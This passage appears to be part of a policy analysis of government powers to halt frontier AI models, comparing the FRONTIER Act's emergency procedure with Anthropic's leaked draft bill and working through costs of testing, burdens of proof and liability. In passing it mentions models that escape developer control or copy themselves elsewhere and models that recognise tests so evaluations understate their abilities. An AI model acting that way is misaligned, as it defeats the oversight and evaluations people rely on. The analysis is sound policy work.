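Under section 8(l), the emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to have a court declare it so. If the Commerce Department feared a catastrophic cyberattack again, it would have to issue a provisional order describing the danger, the conditions for lifting the restrictions, and any available remedy, rather than send a letter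 citing export rules. It could also limit the order to particular users or uses. In Fable's case, it might have blocked only the model's help with hacking.

The clause has a serious gap, because it applies only when catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. An official could cite espionage, or cybercrime that would do less than $1 billion of damage, and use export controls as before. Claiming a smaller danger would then give the government more freedom to stop a model. The developer could sue, but it would presumably have to prove the official's real reason, which would be hard if the official had explained little.

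A rebuttable presumption would help here. If an official withdrew a whole frontier model from the public because of its capabilities, a court could presume that the reason was catastrophic risk unless the government showed otherwise. This would put the burden on the government, which knows why it acted.

Even under section 8, developers have limited protection against a short mistaken stop. The June restrictions lasted 18 days. A provisional order could last two and a half times as long before a judge considered its merits, and the Secretary's deadline for deciding a hearing might not have arrived before the restrictions ended. In a dispute that short, review would come too late, so the developer's main protections would be the written reasons and the chance to fix the problem.

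The exclusive procedure also depends heavily on the Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. Section 8 gives nobody a way to demand an order if the Secretary refuses to issue one. Bullock observed in July that Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If a Secretary wrongly dismissed a warning, the clause would stop every other federal agency from acting on it, unless the president intervened.

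### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published a confidential draft bill on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill as letting the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The harm would have to be on much the same scale as in section 8, but the procedure is very different.

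To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order and make a detailed case separate from any independent evaluator's findings. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. A judge who found the evidence evenly balanced could refuse the order, even if the department's view was reasonable. The court would also have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

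Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the invented case, a judge who counted only the harm from the order would include the $344 million cost of blocking the flagged model but not the far larger cost of releasing it. A judge would probably not ignore a danger that the department had just proved, but unless a sentence is added to cover that harm, a developer's lawyer could argue that Congress had listed the harms that matter and left that one out.

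Hashim argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so the department would have to argue from scratch in each case about what level of risk is acceptable. Hashim thought the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

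Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought that blocking a model obviously had to mean taking it down first and arguing later. Mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, and the developer's chosen evaluator might be the government's only source of information inside the company. He thought the government had shown in June that it would stop a model first, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that had damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. He wanted a formal power that developers could quickly challenge in court.

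An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft's proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A few days later Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, published a longer reply, which Mowshowitz quoted. Cimino said courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers.

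That comparison supports Mowshowitz more than Anthropic. American workplace safety law requires the government to go to court over an imminent danger, but as Mowshowitz noted, the court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The dangerous work can therefore stop at once, before the court hears the full argument.

Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If he was right, the department could have avoided the strict court procedure by sending another letter like June's. Stanciuc, however, reported that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Congress would need to settle this, because the procedure gives a developer little protection if the government can go around it.

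Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later conceded more. He had published a second open letter on regulation by 1 December, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. He then replied to a critic on X, and *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), from the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), includes a full Chinese translation of the reply. Amodei wrote that the draft had been too broad on federal pre-emption, and that federal rules should mainly be a floor that states can go beyond. He took responsibility for the mistakes but said he had not read the draft himself, because it was a quick attempt to put existing proposals into legal language and not a major effort to pass a bill. That description is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that Congress should act on the draft.

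Amodei still favoured making the government justify its decisions to a court. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to develop a rigorous process, so it may end up approving more than it should. He said an agency that must answer to a judge tends to be stricter in practice. He acknowledged that the argument might look self-interested and asked critics not to dismiss it for that reason.

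### Stopping first or arguing first

| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | Commerce Secretary, by letter | Commerce Secretary, by provisional order | Commerce Department, by petition |
| What the government must show | No announced standard | Adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed catastrophe |
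| Who decides | The department | The Secretary, then a court that defers | A court that does not defer |
| How long the stop lasts | Until the department lifts it | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | As the court orders |
| Who bears the risk of error during the dispute | Developer and users | Developer and users | The public |

The invented release illustrates the stakes in the last row. Suppose the model's $400 million in benefits, or its $20 billion in harm if it is dangerous, would be spread evenly over a year, and a court takes 30 days to decide. A model that failed the test has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous. Leaving it on the market for those 30 days has an expected cost of about $230 million, compared with about $28 million for suspending it. For a model that passed, the figures are about $7 million and $33 million, so the government should leave it on the market in the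 meantime.

Stopping the model first is therefore much better when there is some real evidence of danger, even if the model is probably safe. The case for stopping first is stronger if the harm would come early. Once people know how to get round a model's safeguards, attackers have a strong reason to act before the developer fixes the problem, and nobody can recall a model that has copied itself elsewhere. The advantage disappears if officials act on rumours, because most of the models they stop will then be harmless.

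Speed is the easier part of the disagreement to resolve. If a judge could order a temporary stop within hours, as in workplace safety cases, going to court first would expose the public to little extra risk. But the judge would still need to know what the department must show to get the order. A court that required proof that the flagged model was more likely than not to be dangerous would refuse the order, however quickly it ruled, because the probability is only 14 percent.

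Amodei's argument that courts make agencies stricter is partly right. Nobody forced the Commerce Department to explain in June what was wrong with Fable or what had changed by the end of the month, so other developers learned almost nothing about which models are acceptable. But after the Environmental Protection Agency lost the asbestos case, it stopped using its power to ban chemicals instead of using it more rigorously, which suggests the argument has a limit. Requiring an agency to give reasons probably improves its decisions, but a very demanding standard can lead it to stop acting.

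If judges can't defer to the department or the evaluators under Anthropic's draft, they would have to decide for themselves whether a jailbreak exposes a dangerous ability or merely a useful one. Security experts disagreed on that question in June. The FRONTIER Act leaves the judgement to officials, who may know more, but section 8 doesn't require them to use any particular method. A final order must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, in which case the assessment must apply them.

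### Orders against disfavoured companies

The strongest reason to involve a judge early is that officials might use the power to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic had grounds to fear this. Zafar reported that the June restrictions came after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Amodei believes that parts of the government were hostile to Anthropic partly because it had lobbied for stronger regulation. Hashim criticized the draft bill but thought it was clearly the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted.

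None of this proves that the June order was retaliation. The Amazon researchers' finding gave officials a technical reason to act, and the officials lifted the restrictions within three weeks. But the department never published its reasons, so the public cannot rule out a worse motive.

In the invented case, the harm from occasional abuse looks small compared with the harm from a missed danger. A 45-day stop would cost about $49 million if the model were safe and prevent about $2.5 billion in harm if it were dangerous, so one justified order would be worth about fifty unjustified ones. This comparison leaves out the most worrying harm, which is that a company might stay silent about government policy, or change what its models tell people about politics, to avoid an order. A demanding standard of proof would limit such abuse, as Kaplow noted.

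Several of section 8's rules would make abuse harder. The Secretary must give written reasons, send Congress a copy of each order within three days, and publish final orders, redacted where necessary. Provisional orders expire quickly, and the ban on repeating them without new facts would stop an official from keeping a company closed with repeated temporary orders. If the Secretary has published methods, the required assessment would let outsiders check whether a rival's model would fail by the same measure.

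The bill does less about unequal treatment. It doesn't require the Secretary to explain why an order covers one company's model and not a comparable one, which was among Frazier's main complaints about June. A drafter could require every order to list the comparable models the Secretary knows about and explain why it leaves them out. In an emergency, the list could follow a few days later to avoid delaying the stop.

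A company that suspects retaliation would also struggle to reach a judge in time. Section 8 lets courts hear constitutional claims before a final order only if they challenge the section itself or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act. A claim that a particular order punishes a company for its political speech doesn't clearly qualify. Congress could expressly allow such claims and have someone outside the Commerce Department conduct the hearing. The Secretary could still stop a dangerous model immediately under both changes.

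Anthropic's draft would deal with this problem more directly, because a company could show a judge, before losing any customers, that the case against it was weak. The draft would be less useful against threats, because an official who privately warns a company to expect trouble may get what he wants without issuing an order or filing a petition. Mowshowitz was particularly concerned about this kind of abuse. The Cato Institute suggested requiring officials to publicly disclose relevant communications with AI companies, with protection for classified and private information. A company could then show a court those records if an order came soon after it had refused a request.

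## One release decided under each rule

The dispute over stop powers is about what the government must show, and how much that matters is easiest to see on a single model. The invented release has a 2 percent chance of doing $20 billion of harm to third parties. If it is safe, withholding it costs the developer $100 million and its users $300 million. The $10 million test sorts a thousand such models like this:

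| | Flagged | Passed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Chance of danger | 14% | 0.45% | 2% |

As before, the expected cost is $400 million for releasing the model untested, $392 million for withholding it, and $129 million for testing it and following the result. The break-even is 1.96 percent.

The developer can pay at most $2 billion. Assume that victims prove their case one time in four, so the developer expects to pay $500 million for a disaster. If victims always won, the developer would run the test and withhold a flagged model even without a rule, and most of the designs would give the same result.

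### Whether the law covers the model

A threshold should cover the model if testing it is worth the money. For a chance of danger q, the cost of testing and following the result, in millions of dollars, is the price of the test, plus the harm from the fifth of dangerous models it misses, plus the value of the tenth of safe models it wrongly flags:

10 + 4,000q + 40(1 − q) = 50 + 3,960q

Releasing the model untested costs 20,000q. Testing is therefore cheaper when 16,040q is more than 50, which means q is above 0.31 percent. Coverage should be limited to models with q above that value.

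The upper limit for testing is q = 8.0 percent. Above it, withholding the model untested, at a cost of 400(1 − q), costs less than testing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived a corresponding pair of limits for doctors, who should leave patients untreated if their chance of having a disease is below the lower limit, test them if it is between the two, and treat them without testing if it is above the upper limit.

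With a 2 percent chance of danger, the hypothetical model is well inside the range. If a compute threshold missed it, the expected cost would rise by $271 million, from $129 million to $400 million. Covering a model with only a 0.1 percent chance of danger would waste the $10 million spent on testing. A legislature could therefore make 27 developers run an unnecessary test to catch one model like this and still save slightly more than the tests cost. If the duty were heavier than testing, far less over-coverage would be justified.

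### Notice and the duty of care

Under a notice rule that requires the test, this developer releases even a flagged model, because it expects to pay $70 million in damages (14 percent of $500 million) but to lose $86 million by withholding the model. The rule leaves the original problem in place and adds the $10 million cost of a report, bringing the total cost to $410 million.

Under a duty of care, skipping the test is negligent by the Hand formula, because the test prevents $320 million in expected harm and costs $49 million, including the cost of false alarms.

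The developer bears only $19.8 million of that cost, $10 million for the test and $9.8 million in lost revenue. But the test has only a 1.6 percent chance of averting a disaster, so a self-interested developer runs it only if a disaster would cost it at least $19.8 million divided by 0.016, or about $1.24 billion. That figure assumes the developer also pays for disasters that the test misses. If the court excuses a developer that tested, testing removes the entire 2 percent risk of having to pay, and the figure falls to $990 million. This developer expects to pay $500 million if a disaster happens, so it skips the test either way.

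Compulsory insurance could close the gap. If victims win one case in four, the developer's expected bill reaches $1.24 billion only if it can pay about $5 billion, so it would need roughly $3 billion of cover on top of its own assets. The insurer would have to check whether the developer had run the test and charge more if it hadn't. The calculation assumes strict liability, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues is generally a good complement to regulation by insurers.

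### What the state must prove after a flag

Suppose the law requires the test and lets the state stop the model. If the state must prove that a flagged model is more likely than not dangerous, it still fails, because the probability of danger is 14 percent. It fails even though the expected harm from releasing the model is $2.8 billion, compared with $344 million from stopping it.

A single run of this test can never prove danger in any model worth testing, not just this one. The test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by eight. That raises the probability of danger above 50 percent only if it was above 11 percent before the test. But if it was above 8 percent, the regulator should have withheld the model without testing it.

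The state can do better by testing again. A second flag would raise the probability of danger to 57 percent (12.8 dangerous models for every 9.8 safe ones), which is enough for the state to win. If the state stopped only models that the test flagged twice, the total cost would be $159 million. That is more than $129 million because models with one flag and one pass would be released, and each still has a 3.5 percent chance of being dangerous. But it is far less than $410 million, so a demanding standard of proof need not be disastrous if officials can order more tests.

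The repeat has to be independent. Kaur counts a second run only if testers restart with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Even that may not be enough for a model that recognises tests, since the cues it noticed in the first run may also appear in the second.

A state that has to prove only a material risk may succeed after one flag. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses this standard but doesn't define "material" numerically. Any cut-off between 0.45 and 14 percent would sort the tested models correctly. But if a court accepted 2 percent as material, the Secretary of Commerce could also stop the model before anyone had tested it, at a cost of $392 million.

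### When a flag shifts the burden

A rebuttable presumption could treat every flagged model as dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. If the developer has to show only that the model is more likely than not safe, it wins immediately, because a flagged model is 86 percent likely to be safe. The state lost on the same evidence when it carried the burden, so shifting the burden to the developer does not change the outcome, although replacing "dangerous" with "a material risk" did.

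The presumption works if the developer has to show a 98.04 percent probability of safety, the break-even probability. One clean rerun of the test would bring the probability to 96.5 percent, and two would bring it to 99.2 percent. The developer would willingly pay for two reruns because they would give it a 70 percent chance of releasing the model. They would cost $18 million on average, since the developer would stop after another flag.

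The total cost under this rule is $112 million, less than if the state stopped every flagged model, because the reruns clear most of the safe ones. Third parties do slightly worse because a few more dangerous models get through. The law would also have to make the developer report every run, because otherwise the developer could repeat the test until it had two clean results to show.

An if-then commitment can require safeguards instead of a halt. The safeguards described earlier cost $20 million and stop nine disasters in ten. If the developer applies them only after a flag, the total is $124 million: $10 million for the test, $80 million of harm from models that pass, $2 million for safeguards and $32 million of harm from flagged models. If the developer must apply them unless the test rules out danger, and a single pass isn't enough to do that, every model gets them and the total is $70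 million.

With those safeguards on every model, the test is no longer worth running. The safeguards cut the expected harm from a dangerous model to $2 billion, which raises the break-even to 16.7 percent, so even a flagged model should be released. Dropping the test would reduce the total to $60 million. Safeguards on every model remain cheaper than testing and stopping flagged models as long as they prevent at least about 73 percent of disasters. That is a large assumption, because nobody has tried these safeguards against determined attackers.

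Every rule that depends on a flag fails if the test is uninformative. Suppose the test flags 10 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. A flagged model is still 2 percent likely to be dangerous, so stopping flagged models is the same as stopping one model in ten at random, and the total is $409 million. If the state must prove danger, every model is released and the total is $410 million. If the developer must show 98.04 percent safety, it falls just short at 98 percent, rerunning the test doesn't help, and the total is $402 million. The totals hardly differ, but third parties bear $390 million when the burden is on the state, while users bear $294 million when it is on the developer.

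An outside verifier matters because the calculations assume that the developer reports its results honestly. If the developer hides a flag, the expected cost is $410 million instead of $129 million, the same as if nobody could act on the flag. A verifier that charges $5 million is therefore worth hiring if it prevents concealment in more than 1.8 percent of cases. If the developer can ignore what the verifier finds, the rule is only a notice rule with the verifier's fee added.

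### Who pays

The table gives the expected cost to each group in millions of dollars. The developer pays for tests and safeguards, and victims win one case in four.

| Rule | Result | Developer | Users | Third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty before release, or a duty of care alone | Released untested | 10 | 0 | 390 | 400 |
| Developer must prove safety with near certainty | Withheld untested | 98 | 294 | 0 | 392 |
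| Test and notice only | Released even if flagged | 20 | 0 | 390 | 410 |
| State must prove danger more likely than not, one test | Released even if flagged | 20 | 0 | 390 | 410 |
| Same, but the state can order a second test | Stopped after two flags | 16 | 3 | 140 | 159 |
| State must prove a material risk | Stopped after one flag | 22 | 29 | 78 | 129 |
| After a flag, developer must show safety more likely than not | Released even if flagged | 20 | 0 | 390 | 410 |
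| After a flag, developer must show 98.04% safety | Released after two clean reruns | 16 | 6 | 90 | 112 |
| Safeguards after a flag | Released | 15 | 0 | 109 | 124 |
| Safeguards unless danger is ruled out | Released with safeguards | 31 | 0 | 39 | 70 |

Moving from no duty to the 98.04 percent presumption saves $288 million in total and costs the developer $6 million. A developer that lobbied against the presumption would therefore be protecting little money, unless it expected officials to run the rule badly.

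The developer could also pass some of its costs in the table on to its users through higher fees. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) modelled a provider that sells other firms access to its model. For some kinds of safety cost, making the provider liable did not change anyone's profits or the amount spent on safety, because the provider recovered the money by raising its access fees.

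### Changing the numbers

| Total expected cost, $ million | Original case | q = 10% | H = $2 billion | Half of safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | 400 | 2,000 | 40 | 400 |
| Withhold untested | 392 | 360 | 392 | 392 |
| Test, stop if flagged | 129 | 446 | 57 | 286 |
| Safeguards on every model, no test | 60 | 220 | 24 | 60 |

If the chance of danger is 10 percent, refusing the model outright costs less than relying on one test, because a model that passes still has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. A rule requiring the developer to show a 98.04 percent chance that the model is safe would demand two clean runs before release and cost only $167 million. The state would still lose under "more likely than not", because a flagged model would be only 47 percent likely to be dangerous, even though its expected harm would exceed $9 billion.

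If the harm falls to $2 billion, release becomes better than restraint, even for a flagged model, because the break-even probability of harm rises to 16.7 percent. A power to stop the release does more harm than good, and the demanding standard under which the state failed now gives the right answer. A statute that fixed the required probability of safety at 98.04 percent would be much too strict, since about 83 percent would be enough.

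Testing is still better than outright release or refusal when false alarms are more common, but rules that rely on the developer's self-interest no longer work. If the test flags half of the safe models, the developer's own cost of testing rises to $59 million. The developer would then test voluntarily only if it faced a bill of at least $3.7 billion. That is more than it owns, so liability would fail even if victims won every case. A flagged model would have only a 3.2 percent chance of being dangerous, and a court might not consider that risk material.

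False alarms are also harder to measure than missed dangers. Kaur points out that testers can estimate how often they detect a dangerous capability by using a reference model known to have it, but to estimate false alarms they need to know how their method performs on acceptable models.

The catch rate may also be worse than it looks. Models can recognise tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warned that the worst behaviour testers find is usually a lower bound on what a model could do. The extra false alarms cost about as much as halving the catch rate, which brought the total to $289 million.

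### What the model leaves out

Several factors left out of the calculation would have the same effect as changing H or V. For example, the calculation assumes that a release is final, but officials can sometimes withdraw a product. If they could do so after the first $2 billion of harm, the break-even would be 16.7 percent and a flagged model should be released. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compared liability, withdrawal and prior approval when evidence keeps arriving after release. They concluded that regulators should approve leniently and remove liability when a product greatly benefits people other than its maker, as the invented model does.

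Their advice depends on bad news arriving gradually. In their model, losses build up while the product stays on the market, and the regulator withdraws it once the evidence is bad enough. With an AI model, the first bad news could be the $20 billion disaster. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, studied activities whose harm becomes clearer only after they begin, when they are hard to undo. Releasing a model with published weights would be similarly hard to undo.

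The break-even also depends on what foreign models can do. If a foreign model already gave attackers nine-tenths of the help this one would, withholding this one would prevent only $2 billion of harm, and the break-even would again be 16.7 percent. If users could also get nine-tenths of the benefit from the foreign model, V would fall in proportion and the break-even would return to 1.96 percent. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's acknowledgement that its framework would reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

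Permanently lost benefits move the break-even in the same direction. In the model, a safe release is worth $400 million, but the loss could be far larger if a delay deprived patients of a treatment or led a company to abandon a line of research. At $4 billion, the break-even would again be 16.7 percent.

A company also releases many models. If it released ten like this one untested, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 18 percent. If it tested each and withheld the flagged ones, the chance of releasing a dangerous one would be about 4 percent. Regulators can also learn from each release about the next, which a calculation for one model omits. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) found that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about a technology's risks over time. A rule that looks too cautious for one release may be justified if the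 delay produces evidence that helps with the next nine.

The calculations are crudest in their treatment of officials, who are assumed to read the test correctly and act in good faith. An official who made every developer pay for the test and then stopped every model would cost $402 million, almost the same as having no rule. Even total abuse of the power therefore looks nearly harmless, because the calculations leave out how fear of an order could silence companies.
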